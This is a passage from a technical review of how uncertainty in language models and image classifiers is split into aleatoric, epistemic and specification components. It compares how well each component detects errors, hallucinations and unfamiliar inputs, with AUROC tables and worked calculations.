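| CoQAR-U | Gemma E4B | 0.771 | 0.761 | 0.608 |
| CoQAR-U | Mixed | 0.787 | 0.771 | 0.711 |
| AmbigQA | Gemma E2B | 0.658 | 0.501 | 0.544 |
| AmbigQA | Gemma E4B | 0.668 | 0.486 | 0.535 |
| AmbigQA | Mixed | 0.602 | 0.507 | 0.454 |

Specification uncertainty performs best in every row, though only moderately well on AmbigQA. The standard aleatoric component is no better than guessing at recognising ambiguous questions, although ambiguity is supposed to be one of its main sources. This is probably because models choose one interpretation and answer that. *MAQA* (2024), a benchmark of questions with several answers, similarly suggests that ambiguity in AmbigQA hardly affects other uncertainty scores because most of the questions appear to ask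 for a single answer.

The aleatoric component must therefore mostly measure something other than ambiguity on AmbigQA. A clear factual question normally has one right answer, so a model that knew it would have almost no aleatoric uncertainty. When the component is high for such a question, it is probably measuring the model's ignorance, which spreads probability over several answers. This would explain why the component detects errors so well and ambiguity so poorly.

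The clarifications may also give information beyond what the user could have meant. Averaging over them raised Gemma E2B's accuracy by 10.3 percentage points on ambiguous questions and by 10.1 points on clear ones, which should have needed no clarification. GPT-5.6 Luna had instructions to add conditions that fit real-world facts, so it may have given Gemma E2B useful hints. Averaging over several versions of a question might also have improved accuracy by itself.

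Specification uncertainty sometimes also reflects a lack of knowledge. In the mixed ensemble, it detected errors on clear AmbigQA questions with an AUROC of 0.723, slightly higher than the residual component's 0.720. A model that lacks the answer may respond differently each time the wording changes.

Separating the specification component did not improve error detection. The residual component's AUROC was 0.03 to 0.06 lower than the standard aleatoric component's in all six text tests. The three-way split is more useful for deciding when to ask the user a question.

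### What remains after clarification

Earlier methods also used clarifications but labelled the resulting terms differently. In *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023) keep one model fixed and vary the input, whereas a deep ensemble keeps the input fixed and varies the model. With one model, the decomposition becomes

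H(p̄) = (1/K) Σ_z KL(p_z‖p̄) + (1/K) Σ_z H(p_z)

Hou and colleagues call disagreement across clarifications aleatoric because it comes from ambiguous input. They use the average entropy that remains after clarification to estimate epistemic uncertainty. In a deep ensemble, by contrast, disagreement between its models is epistemic and the remaining average entropy is aleatoric. A result about "epistemic uncertainty" from one method therefore can't be used to confirm or contradict a result from the other.

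*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (Walha, Gruber and colleagues, 2025) keeps Hou and colleagues' labels but replaces ordinary entropy with *von Neumann entropy*, which allows for degrees of similarity between answers. This is the entropy of the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes how similar the answers are. For two equally likely answers with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. The entropy is 0.69 nats if the answers are unrelated (s = 0) and zero if they are identical (s = 1). With a similarity of 0.8, the eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1 and the entropy is 0.33, whereas semantic entropy would have to count the answers as either the same or different.

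Vashurin and colleagues object that uncertainty can remain after clarification even if the model isn't missing any knowledge. A perfect model asked to predict a particular toss of a fair coin has 0.69 nats of uncertainty, and clarifying the question cannot reduce it. Calling that uncertainty epistemic would wrongly suggest that the model could be improved. They show that Hou and colleagues' labels are correct only if the fully clarified question has only one possible outcome.

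Hou and colleagues state a similar condition, assuming that ambiguity in the input is the only source of aleatoric uncertainty. They acknowledge that their use of "epistemic" departs from the traditional definition, and they focus on measuring the ambiguity. Their assumption is reasonable for many factual questions. For example, once a user has specified the race and the year, there is usually one winner, and any remaining uncertainty comes from the model.

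With only one model, ignorance could appear only in the entropy that remains. Vashurin and colleagues reply that an epistemic estimate of zero doesn't mean the model has no epistemic uncertainty. This is true, but the remaining entropy could still contain ignorance. On clear AmbigQA questions, their residual aleatoric component detects errors with AUROCs from 0.72 to 0.81. These questions have one right answer, so the component is better described as measuring ignorance than irreducible randomness.

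The disagreement therefore depends on the type of question. When a question asks for a specific historical fact, the remaining entropy comes mostly from the model's ignorance, but with a coin toss or a request to name any one of several things, some entropy would remain no matter how much the model knew.

### Errors and unfamiliar inputs

Vashurin and colleagues also tested whether the components can be used to detect out-of-distribution inputs. They trained 20 image classifiers from random starting weights, each on its own random resample of ImageNet. For music, they trained 20 small classifiers to identify a piano recording's composer from the output of a fixed audio model. They did not use language models because developers often don't disclose the training data, which makes it hard to know which inputs would be unfamiliar.

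They hid part of each photograph or recording and used generative models to fill the gap in five plausible ways, which served as clarifications. The unfamiliar images came from ImageNet-R, a set of artworks and other renditions of ImageNet objects, and the unfamiliar recordings came from a different music collection. The table shows AUROCs at three levels of masking, from least to most. The percentages are of the area around the object for photographs and of the recording's length for music.

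| Task | Share hidden | Residual aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels for photographs | 10%, 50%, 100% | 0.863, 0.771, 0.821 | 0.846, 0.755, 0.742 |
| Unfamiliar images | 10%, 50%, 100% | 0.861, 0.809, 0.459 | 0.856, 0.815, 0.640 |
| Wrong composers | 10%, 30%, 50% | 0.755, 0.709, 0.657 | 0.653, 0.621, 0.616 |
| Unfamiliar recordings | 10%, 30%, 50% | 0.499, 0.478, 0.399 | 0.715, 0.784, 0.804 |

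The residual aleatoric component detects errors better than the epistemic component in all six tests. The epistemic component is much better at recognising unfamiliar recordings, but for images it is clearly better only when the mask is largest. Vashurin and colleagues point out that hiding part of a familiar photograph makes it unusual too, so the image test partly compares two kinds of unfamiliar input. They add that when an input is unfamiliar, each member of a deep ensemble may spread its probability across several answers rather than confidently disagree with the others.

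Malinin and Gales found a similar pattern in translation, where disagreement was most useful for recognising unfamiliar inputs and total uncertainty for finding poor outputs. A model can be wrong about familiar inputs for reasons that all its training runs share. The music test has only 100 familiar recordings, but the measures differ widely in how well they recognise unfamiliar ones.

### Why captioning gave the opposite ranking

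In all four ensembles in Xiao and Wang's captioning experiments, hallucination correlated more strongly with epistemic uncertainty than with aleatoric uncertainty. Several differences between the studies could explain why question answering gave the opposite result.

The amount of harmless variety may matter most. A captioner can choose among many acceptable words at each position, which raises the aleatoric component even when nothing is wrong. Vashurin and colleagues removed most of this variety from their text tests by using semantic entropy, which merges different wordings of the same answer, and by leaving out questions with several interpretations. The aleatoric component should then be near zero when every member knows the correct answer, so high values are more likely to indicate errors. They do not report error detection for the ambiguous questions, where the aleatoric component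 would probably detect errors less well.

The ensembles also differ. Xiao and Wang trained their captioning networks separately, while the Gemma copies share pretrained weights and fine-tuning questions. Copies this similar may rarely disagree about a wrong answer. But shared weights can't fully explain this, because the aleatoric component also did better in the mixed ensemble and, in its residual form, among the 20 separately trained image classifiers.

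The studies define errors differently. In captioning, an error was a single word naming an object absent from the photograph. In question answering, it was a whole answer that disagreed in meaning with the reference or passage, including a failure to answer. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, criticise the wider literature for comparing results that rest on different definitions of correctness. The measures differ here too, since Xiao and Wang used correlation and Vashurin and colleagues used AUROC.

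No experiment has changed these factors one at a time. A useful first experiment would keep the ensembles the same, add questions with several valid answers, and count each of those answers as correct. This would restore the variety found in captioning.

### Questions with several correct answers

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, study questions that have several correct answers even when their meaning is clear. Several drugs can treat type 2 diabetes, for example, and clarifying the question would not narrow them to one. The researchers describe the truth as a probability distribution p* over correct answers. If p is the model's prediction, they define aleatoric uncertainty as H(p*) and epistemic uncertainty as KL(p*‖p), which are the Bayes risk and the excess risk of the log score.

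If there is only one correct answer, H(p*) is zero and the epistemic uncertainty is −log p(correct answer). Tomov and colleagues prove that high entropy then guarantees high epistemic uncertainty. With two possible answers, for instance, an entropy of at least 0.61 nats means that neither has a probability above 0.7, so the epistemic uncertainty is at least 0.36 nats.

Low entropy gives a weaker guarantee because a model can be confidently wrong, but a model with a low average loss cannot be confidently wrong often. Suppose a model's average loss is 0.3 nats and it assigns one answer a probability of at least 0.98 in 80% of its predictions. Each confident error has a loss of at least 3.91 nats, so at most 0.3/(3.91 × 0.8), or about 10%, of the confident predictions can be wrong.

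Similar results hold for an ensemble's epistemic component, which cannot exceed the entropy of the averaged prediction. If this component is high, the total entropy is high, and so is the true epistemic uncertainty. These theorems help explain the results on clear questions. When only one answer is correct, any probability a member assigns to other answers reflects a gap in its knowledge. The computed aleatoric component can then be a good measure of epistemic uncertainty as Tomov and colleagues define it.

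Both guarantees fail when a question has several correct answers. If a model gives three answers a probability of one third each, all three may be equally correct, or only one may be. The epistemic uncertainty is zero in the first case and 1.10 nats in the second, but the model's prediction is the same in both, so no function of it can distinguish them. An ensemble does not solve this. If three members are each certain of a different answer, the epistemic component reaches its maximum of 1.10 nats, even if the three answers are equally correct and the averaged prediction therefore matches the truth exactly.

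To test this on real questions, Tomov and colleagues built two datasets, MAQA* and AmbigQA*, and estimated p* by counting how often each answer appears in text together with key terms from the question. For "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?", the counts were 31 for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen, which gives probabilities of 0.35, 0.36 and 0.29. For a question asking for a princess in *Frozen*, Elsa received 0.67 and Anna 0.33. According to *Structurally Separated Uncertainty in Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026), the MAQA* counts come from three text collections, and the dataset's questions are the originals, rephrased to ask for a single answer.

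Tomov and colleagues report that existing uncertainty methods performed close to random on these datasets. This is a serious result for estimating how far a model's probabilities are from the truth, but it is less relevant to hallucination. A model that answers "heat" 98% of the time and "fuel" or "oxygen" 1% of the time each is never wrong, yet its epistemic uncertainty is 1.9 nats because its probabilities differ so much from the word co-occurrence counts. A model that gives a question's only correct answer a probability of 0.15 has the same epistemic uncertainty. The counts are also only a rough guide to how often a model should give each answer.

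Staliūnaitė and colleagues measured errors directly, counting any valid answer as correct. They found that uncertainty scores predicted errors better on clear questions than on ambiguous ones. They then trained a model to estimate whether each question was ambiguous and used its output to adjust the error predictions. For Qwen3-14B on AmbigQA, this raised the prediction rejection ratio of semantic entropy from 0.42 to 0.51, where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. On TriviaQA, whose questions are mostly clear, the ratio rose from 0.64 to 0.76.

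Some of the gain may come from other information that the estimated ambiguity labels contain about errors, such as how difficult a question is. Using the true labels instead gave smaller improvements, to 0.47 and 0.67. Ambiguous questions were also harder for the models, even though they had more acceptable answers.

A third dataset shows how strongly the definition of an error can affect results. It contains yes/no questions, such as whether the Middle Ages were the Dark Ages. If the evidence conflicts, both answers count as correct, so Qwen3-14B got every ambiguous question right. Semantic entropy alone had a ratio of 0.09, but adding the true ambiguity labels raised it to 0.97 because they identified questions the model could not get wrong. The test set has only 100 questions.

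Staliūnaitė and colleagues also tested a method by Yadkori and colleagues (2024) that is meant to isolate epistemic uncertainty by prompting one model repeatedly. The model answers a question, then answers it again with its earlier answer included in the prompt. The method assumes that the earlier answer will affect the new one if the model lacks knowledge, but not if the model has learned several valid answers.

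The score is the mutual information between successive answers, estimated from how often they occur together. Suppose a model gives two answers equally often. If the second answer is independent of the first, each pair has a probability of 0.25 and the score is zero. If the model repeats its first answer 90% of the time, the score is 0.37 nats. The entropy of a single answer is 0.69 nats in both cases, so the score could in principle separate ignorance from harmless variety, which entropy cannot do here. The method resembles Johnson and colleagues' method of comparing pairs of answers but does not need special training data.

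In practice, the method did poorly. With Qwen3-14B, its prediction rejection ratio was 0.01 on AmbigQA and 0.20 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.42 and 0.64 for semantic entropy. The AmbigQA result is especially disappointing because the test accepted all valid answers, which should have suited a method designed to ignore harmless variation among answers. Chatbots may respond to an answer in the prompt for reasons unrelated to their knowledge, such as a tendency to agree or to offer something new. These results come from one implementation, so they don't rule out better versions.

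### Disagreement between different language models

Models from different developers are less likely to share training data and mistakes than copies of one model. Till, Smeaton and colleagues (2025), in *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations*, tested whether combining answers from different models helps. They used 15 models with 6 billion to 141 billion weights on 11 sets of questions about reasoning and general or specialist knowledge.

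For each question, they collected about 40 answers, divided evenly among the models in a team. They grouped equivalent answers and took the largest group as the team's answer. They measured the team's uncertainty by the entropy over the groups, which they call *consortium entropy*. For comparison, they drew all the answers from one model. The table shows the average change in AUROC for 586 teams of strong models with similar abilities.

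| Comparison | Change in AUROC | Teams that improved |
|---|---|---|
| Best model in the team | +1.8% | 92% |
| Median model in the team | +5.6% | 100% |
| Worst model in the team | +18.8% | 100% |

Consortium entropy measures total uncertainty, so it doesn't isolate the epistemic component. Till and colleagues had the answers needed to estimate that component by subtracting the average entropy of the individual models, but they did not report that calculation.

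Their results still suggest that disagreement between models adds useful information. Till and colleagues propose that strong models make more consistent mistakes than weak ones, which makes those mistakes hard to detect with one model's entropy. Comparing several models can reveal such a mistake if they don't all make it. This may be why teams' advantage over the best single model became more reliable as the team's average strength increased.

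The team and the single model give different answers and therefore make different errors, which complicates the comparison. A team's vote may correct some errors that would have been hard to detect, which would raise its AUROC even if its entropy were no more informative. Comparing both scores on the same answers would avoid this problem. Vashurin and colleagues did this for their mixed ensemble and found that adding disagreement to the aleatoric component improved the AUROC by at most 0.018.

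## Whether the two estimates measure separate things

The tests in captioning, reasoning and question answering use the epistemic component to measure ignorance and the aleatoric component to measure randomness. If the components don't track those concepts, a higher AUROC for one of them does little to explain why models make mistakes. Most of the evidence on this comes from image classification, where the two components are much more strongly correlated than the concepts seem to be.

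### Objections to entropy and mutual information

In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues list properties that a good measure of each kind of uncertainty should have. A measure of epistemic uncertainty should be highest for a learner with no information. It should grow if the ensemble members' predictions spread out around the same average, and stay the same if all the predictions shift without spreading. The table applies the entropy formula to the predictions of four very large ensembles on a yes/no question, with values in nats.

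| Members' probabilities for "yes" | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.193 |
| Half at 0 and half at 1 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.693 | 0.666 | 0.027 |
| Spread evenly from 0.45 to 0.85 | 0.647 | 0.617 | 0.030 |

Spreading an ensemble's probabilities of "yes" evenly from 0 to 1 is the usual way to represent complete ignorance, yet most of the resulting uncertainty counts as aleatoric. The epistemic component is more than three times as high when half the members are certain of "yes" and half of "no", although that ensemble arguably represents more knowledge because it rules out every probability in between. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information, the measure used for the epistemic component, captures conflict rather than ignorance.

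The two narrower ensembles are equally spread out, but their epistemic components differ. Wimmer and colleagues report these components as 0.04 and 0.08 bits. Direct calculation gives 0.039 and 0.043 bits, so the objection holds, but the difference is much smaller than they report.

They also claim that mutual information can fail to grow when predictions spread out around the same average. This seems to be a mistake. If the average prediction stays fixed, so does the total entropy, and because entropy is concave, spreading the predictions can only lower the members' average entropy. Mutual information is the difference between the two, so it must rise. Their example changes the average from 0.7 to 0.5, so it doesn't test the claim.

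The aleatoric component has a different problem because it depends on what the learner doesn't know. For the ensemble spread from 0 to 1, the true randomness of the answer could be anything from zero to 0.693 nats, and the estimate of 0.500 is just the average over those possibilities. Wimmer and colleagues also question whether the two parts should add up to the total. A learner that has seen no data should have the highest possible total and epistemic uncertainty. If both have the same maximum, the aleatoric part must be zero, even when the outcome is random.

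The experiments used image classifiers, with ensembles of ten networks and a *Laplace approximation*, which draws its members from a bell curve around one trained network's weights. In three of four tests, the aleatoric component started high and fell as the training data grew from 1% to 100% of the available images, when it should have stayed level or risen towards its true value. Shrinking the images to as little as 3 × 3 pixels made accuracy collapse, but the epistemic component of the ten-network ensembles stayed close to zero.

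The split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty also depended on how the members were made. Wimmer and colleagues trained classifiers to tell tall rectangles from wide ones, then tested them on nearly square shapes. The Laplace approximation counted most of the uncertainty as epistemic, while the deep ensemble's aleatoric component rose, as expected for borderline cases.

### Replies and alternatives

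In *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, Kirsch defends mutual information as an estimate of how far additional data would reduce a prediction's uncertainty. He argues that this interpretation only requires the training procedure to respond to new data in an approximately Bayesian way. The divided ensemble in the table fits this interpretation, because a single observed answer would show which half is right. For the evenly spread ensemble, the probability would still be uncertain after one answer.

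One can use decision theory to reply to the complaint that total uncertainty is the same for the ignorant and the divided ensemble. Bickford Smith and colleagues define uncertainty as the loss a decision-maker expects after choosing the best available action. This definition gives entropy if the loss is the log score, and variance if the loss is the squared error of a single number. Both ensembles predict "yes" with probability one half, so someone who has to predict only the next answer expects the same loss from either.

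*Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) responds to the criticism of entropy with measures that treat each label separately. Using the variance of a label's probability as the epistemic part would solve one of the problems in the table, because the two narrower ensembles would both score 0.013. But the divided ensemble would score 0.25 and the ignorant one only 0.083, so variance also measures conflict more than ignorance.

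A more radical option is a *credal set*, a set of probability distributions without weights. Unlike a single uniform distribution, it can distinguish knowing nothing from knowing that all outcomes are equally likely. Wimmer and colleagues caution that such sets don't necessarily make it easier to divide uncertainty into two parts.

The dispute matters more for identifying the cause of errors than for detecting them. A detector only has to score wrong answers higher than right ones, and a measure of disagreement among ensemble members might do that well. But if the measure misses an error on a question that no member can answer, that is not evidence against ignorance as the cause.

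### How closely the components move together

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) measured how much the components overlap in practice in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*. They compared 19 ways of estimating uncertainty on two image datasets, ImageNet and the smaller CIFAR-10. The entropy formula applies to twelve of the methods, including a deep ensemble of five networks, because each produces a set of predictions. On ImageNet, they trained each method with five random seeds.

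On ImageNet, the *rank correlation* between the two components was at least 0.78 for all 12 methods and reached 0.99. Rank correlation compares only the order of the scores, so a value of 1 means both components put the images in the same order. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was at least 0.93 for 11 of the 12 methods.

Some overlap is unavoidable because ImageNet contains fewer ambiguous images than clear ones, so models also know less about the ambiguous ones. To estimate how much, Mucsányi and colleagues treated the entropy of the labels that several people had given each image as the true aleatoric uncertainty and compared it with the models' epistemic uncertainty. The correlation was at most 0.45, so they attribute most of the overlap between the components to the formula.

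That comparison may understate the unavoidable part, because the human labels contain many ties and only a few votes per image, and this noise lowers any correlation with them. Even the methods' best estimates of aleatoric uncertainty mostly correlated with the labels at only 0.37 to 0.46. An epistemic component that reaches 0.45 therefore tracks human disagreement about as well as scores chosen for that purpose.

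Two scores with a rank correlation of only 0.15 provide better evidence that the overlap is avoidable. One was the uncertainty of an ordinary network, and the other was the Mahalanobis score, which measures how far an image's internal representation lies from those of the training images. The Mahalanobis score was best at recognising unfamiliar images and almost unrelated to human disagreement. However, its developers' method requires examples of unfamiliar images, and Mucsányi and colleagues supplied examples with the same kinds of distortion that they used in the test. The score lost its lead when they made the distortions stronger.

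Each component also performed well at the other's task. The aleatoric component was almost always better than the epistemic one at detecting distorted images, which is usually considered a test of epistemic uncertainty. But distortion also makes an image harder to read, so a higher aleatoric score may be appropriate. For translation and piano recordings, by contrast, disagreement was clearly better at detecting unfamiliar inputs.

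If the epistemic and aleatoric estimates rank outputs in nearly the same order, a small difference in how well they predict errors may depend on a few outputs or on estimation noise. The difference can't establish that epistemic uncertainty predicts errors better than aleatoric uncertainty, since each estimate contains some of both.

The benchmark is now mainly of historical interest. Its ImageNet models use ResNet-50, a 2015 network design, and choose one label from a fixed list. Even within the benchmark, the ranking of the methods differed substantially between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet on nine of the 13 tasks. De Jong and colleagues followed it up in 2024 by reducing the amount of training data, which should increase epistemic uncertainty.

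Language models may show less overlap. In Chae and Kim's captioning ensemble, the components had a correlation of 0.45, but this is a Pearson correlation, so it isn't directly comparable. In Vashurin and colleagues' question-answering tests, the components' AUROCs often differed by more than 0.10, which couldn't happen if the components ranked the answers almost identically. But this doesn't prove that they measure different things, because the epistemic component could be a noisier version of the same signal. Its estimates from a few sampled answers are noisy.

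### Why disagreement can shrink in larger models

Kirsch describes a further problem that he calls *epistemic uncertainty collapse*. It is easiest to see in an ensemble whose members are themselves ensembles. Suppose half of all possible models are certain that the next word is "horse" and half that it is "bike". If each member is a single model, the epistemic component over many members is 0.69 nats. If each member is the average of 10 models, most members give "horse" a probability near one half, and the component falls to about 0.05 nats. With 100 models per member, it is about 0.005. The individual models still disagree as much as before, but the epistemic component measures only disagreement between members, and averaging makes the members more alike.

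To demonstrate this, Kirsch trained 24 image networks on CIFAR-10 and grouped them in several ways, from 24 groups of one to two groups of 12. As the groups grew, the disagreement between them shrank and became a slightly worse way to identify photographs of house numbers as unfamiliar.

He suggests that a single wide network may behave similarly, because its layers average over many internal units. In related theory, infinitely wide networks trained under certain conditions all reach the same predictions regardless of their starting weights. Their disagreement would then be zero even if the training data were scarce and more data would change every prediction.

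Kirsch tested the effect of width with ensembles of ten small networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, using pictures of clothing as the unfamiliar inputs. In the table, the gap is the average score for clothing minus the average score for digits.

| Width of the networks | AUROC, epistemic | AUROC, total | Gap, epistemic | Gap, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 0.824 | 0.833 | 0.188 | 0.482 |
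| 4× | 0.840 | 0.845 | 0.169 | 0.362 |
| 32× | 0.847 | 0.851 | 0.099 | 0.285 |
| 128× | 0.848 | 0.851 | 0.100 | 0.275 |

The epistemic gap fell by 47% from the narrowest to the widest networks, but the AUROC rose slightly, so the smaller disagreement ranked inputs no worse. A threshold chosen for the narrow networks would miss more unfamiliar inputs in the wide ones. Setting a separate threshold for each width could avoid this.

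The word "collapse" also implies that the change was more specific to disagreement than these numbers support. The aleatoric gap, which is the total gap minus the epistemic gap, fell by 40%, from 0.294 to 0.175. The wide networks became more confident in general, and disagreement fell only slightly more. However, Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), whose digit experiment Kirsch reproduced, found that unfamiliar inputs became much harder to recognise with networks trained on CIFAR-10.

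Kirsch also extracted ten smaller networks from one wide digit-recognition network by switching off different parts of it. They disagreed nearly as much as ten separately trained networks. This is consistent with hidden diversity inside the wide network, but his method selected parts that differed as much as possible while still recognising digits, so some of the disagreement may come from the selection. He says the results don't establish averaging as the cause.

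These experiments used simple curves, digits and photographs, not language models, and Kirsch extends the idea to large pretrained models only as a hypothesis. The results of Vashurin and colleagues provide little evidence, since moving from the smaller to the larger Gemma model raised the epistemic component's AUROC for wrong answers on AmbigQA but lowered it on CoQAR-U. Their ensemble members are also fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model, which is a simpler reason for them to agree. A proper test would pretrain several models at each of several sizes on the same data and compare how much the models disagree at each size.

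### Errors that all members share

Even small, very different models will agree on a falsehood if it is common in their training data. This problem is separate from collapse. Adding internal diversity might restore disagreement that averaging had hidden, but it would not help when every version of the model has learned the same wrong answer.

The *Bregman decomposition*, which Mucsányi and colleagues also tested, has a term for such errors. It divides a model's expected loss into aleatoric uncertainty, epistemic uncertainty (disagreement between members) and *bias*, the distance from the truth to the members' central prediction. If the true probabilities are (0.9, 0.1) and every member predicts (0.1, 0.9), the expected loss under the log score is 2.08 nats, of which 0.33 are aleatoric, none are epistemic and 1.76 are bias. The entropy formula has no bias term because it doesn't use the true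 probabilities.

On ordinary ImageNet photographs, most methods' uncertainty scores had a rank correlation of at least 0.8 with bias. Image classifiers thus tend to be uncertain where their shared prediction is poor, even though the formula doesn't measure the error itself. The correlation weakened as Mucsányi and colleagues distorted the images, and even when the average correlation is high, some errors can be both shared and confident.

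For language models, the AUROC of total uncertainty gives an upper bound on the share of errors that are confident and shared. If a share s of all errors have zero total uncertainty, the AUROC is at most 1 − s/2. In the test by Vashurin and colleagues, the smaller Gemma ensemble had an AUROC of 0.844 on AmbigQA, so at most 31% of its wrong answers had zero total uncertainty. For the mixed ensemble, with an AUROC of 0.769, the limit is 46%. The actual shares may be far lower, and these limits don't cover errors with slight uncertainty.

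It would be more useful to count the questions on which every member gives the same wrong answer, as a share of all the questions the ensemble gets wrong. Any study that has each member's answers could calculate this. The study should compare the result with the agreement expected by chance, because two models that both get a two-option question wrong must choose the same wrong answer.

A model's internal state may sometimes reveal an error that isn't apparent from its answers. In an example from Liang and colleagues, a small Qwen model repeatedly gives the same wrong answer to a mathematics question, so the entropy over meanings is low, but the model's internal state lies near a direction associated with uncertainty. This example illustrates the possibility but doesn't measure how often such errors can be detected.

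### Whether two categories are enough

Bickford Smith and colleagues argue that the trouble lies in the vocabulary as well as the formula, because researchers use two words for too many quantities. They find four meanings of "aleatoric uncertainty":

- the entropy that would remain in a model's predictions after unlimited training data
- the entropy of the process that produced the training data
- the entropy of the process that produces the test data
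- the average entropy of the current members, which is the aleatoric component

The entropy a model would have after unlimited training data, the entropy of the test data, and the average entropy of an ensemble's members can differ widely. A model that sees only the two preceding words and must choose between "his mind" and "her mind" would still have an entropy of 0.69 nats after unlimited data. The full sentence determines the right word, so the entropy of the test data is zero. If the training data so far contain only sentences about women, the members' average entropy could also be close to zero, because they have seen only "her".

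"Epistemic uncertainty" also has several meanings. It can refer to the fall in predictive entropy that unlimited data would bring, the entropy of the model's weights, or the mutual information between the weights and the output. Uncertainty about the weights need not affect predictions, since many settings of the weights can give the same output. If every member of an ensemble gives equal probability to all 365 days for an unknown birthday, learning the date would reduce the entropy by 5.90 nats, but the mutual information is zero because the members all make the same prediction.

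Bickford Smith and colleagues suggest that mutual information is better understood as an approximate measure of how much the next observation would reduce uncertainty about the model's weights. That would explain why it is useful for choosing training data, as Depeweg and colleagues found, even if it doesn't measure everything the model doesn't know.

Their alternative defines uncertainty as the lowest expected loss among the available actions. Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1, declining to answer has a loss of 0.2 and a right answer has a loss of 0. If the ensemble gives its best answer a probability of 0.7, answering has an expected loss of 0.3, so the ensemble should decline, and its uncertainty for this decision is 0.2. The result is the same whether the other 0.3 comes from spread within members or from disagreement between them. A system that can only answer or decline therefore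 does not need the decomposition, provided that its averaged probabilities are accurate.

The case for keeping the categories is that many systems can do more than that. Vashurin and colleagues link each of their three components to an action: asking the user to clarify the question reduces specification uncertainty, improving the model reduces epistemic uncertainty, and declining to answer is the only way to avoid the residual aleatoric uncertainty. They cite Sale and colleagues (2026) for the view that the boundary between reducible and irreducible uncertainty depends on the information available, including whether the user can clarify an ambiguous prompt. Liang and colleagues say it also depends on the inputs, outputs and models being considered.

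Some evidence suggests that a finer division separates the causes better. The standard aleatoric component was almost as good as specification uncertainty at detecting incomplete CoQAR-U passages. After Vashurin and colleagues separated out specification uncertainty, the remaining aleatoric component had AUROCs of only 0.54 to 0.58 and the epistemic component 0.52 to 0.53, so specification uncertainty had captured nearly all of the signal about missing information.

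But the recommended actions help only if the estimates are accurate. On unambiguous AmbigQA questions, the residual aleatoric component seems to measure mostly the model's lack of knowledge. A system that relied on the aleatoric label would treat this uncertainty as irreducible and decline to answer, even though looking up the fact would have removed it.

### What a fair comparison needs

A comparison of the components should include questions whose ambiguity the researchers know in advance. To create such questions, researchers could train models on text about fictional people, mentioning some people a hundred times and others once, and giving some questions one valid answer and others two. If the components measure what they are named for, the aleatoric one should rise with the number of valid answers and the epistemic one should rise as mentions become rarer. It would make sense to ask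 which component detects more false statements only after checking this. Labels from several people are a weaker measure of ambiguity, because annotators also disagree when they are careless or badly informed.

Both components should also use the same outputs and the same correction for length. Differences in scale don't affect AUROC, but they do affect sums of the components and penalties during decoding, so such penalties are best compared at equal hallucination rates. Sampling can add more relative noise to the epistemic component, so the test should show whether that component's AUROC keeps rising with more samples or ensemble members.

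Separate confidence intervals for the two AUROCs are not enough, because both scores come from the same outputs. If each AUROC has a standard error of 0.03 and their estimates have a correlation r, the standard error of the difference is

0.03 × √(2(1 − r))

The standard error of the difference between the two AUROCs is 0.042 if their correlation, r, is zero, but only 0.013 if r is 0.9. A gap of 0.03 would be inconclusive in the first case and more than two standard errors in the second. Researchers can estimate a confidence interval for the difference by repeatedly resampling the questions and recalculating both AUROCs. They should also retrain the ensembles, because resampling questions doesn't measure how much the result depends on one set of networks.

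Finally, a component with the lower AUROC may still be useful if it adds information to the other. Suppose errors score d₁ standard deviations higher than correct outputs on the aleatoric component and d₂ higher on the epistemic one. If both scores follow bell curves of equal width and have a correlation ρ among errors and among correct outputs, the best weighted sum separates the groups by d standard deviations, where

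d² = (d₁² + d₂² − 2ρd₁d₂) / (1 − ρ²)

With d₁ at 1.2 and d₂ at 1.0, the components have AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.76. If ρ is 0.3, combining them raises the AUROC to 0.83. If ρ is 0.83, the combined AUROC stays at 0.80, so the epistemic component adds nothing even though it is a good detector by itself. At higher correlations, the best weight for the epistemic component becomes negative, so a test that only adds the two scores together could miss useful information.

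## What deep ensembles cost and what can replace them

A model with fixed weights makes only one prediction at each position, so estimating disagreement requires either more models or some way of varying the one available. Deep ensembles are the most direct option and need no change to the model. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) points out that each member uses the standard training procedure, without a special loss function or additional tuning. The main drawback is the computing resources that several complete models require.

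### Why train the networks separately

Networks that start from different random weights tend to make different mistakes. In *Deep Ensembles*, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) compared separately trained image classifiers with variants of a single trained network. They made the variants by switching off random parts of the network, moving its weights in random directions, or drawing new weights from a bell curve fitted to the weights from the last steps of training.

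They measured disagreement as the share of images that a variant labelled differently from the original, divided by the variant's error rate. A variant with 90% accuracy that labels 8% of images differently scores 0.08/0.10 = 0.8. Dividing by the error rate corrects for accuracy, because a less accurate network disagrees with others more by making more random mistakes. At similar accuracy, separately trained networks disagreed more than any of the variants. The gap was wider for harder datasets and more powerful networks.

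More disagreement does not necessarily make a better uncertainty score. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) tested 13 ensembles of image classifiers on familiar photographs and on less familiar ones, which showed the same kinds of objects but came from other sources or were distorted. The members disagreed more about the less familiar photographs. But among photographs with the same average member uncertainty, they disagreed almost equally about both groups. On these data, disagreement therefore added almost nothing to the members' own uncertainty as a sign of unfamiliar input.

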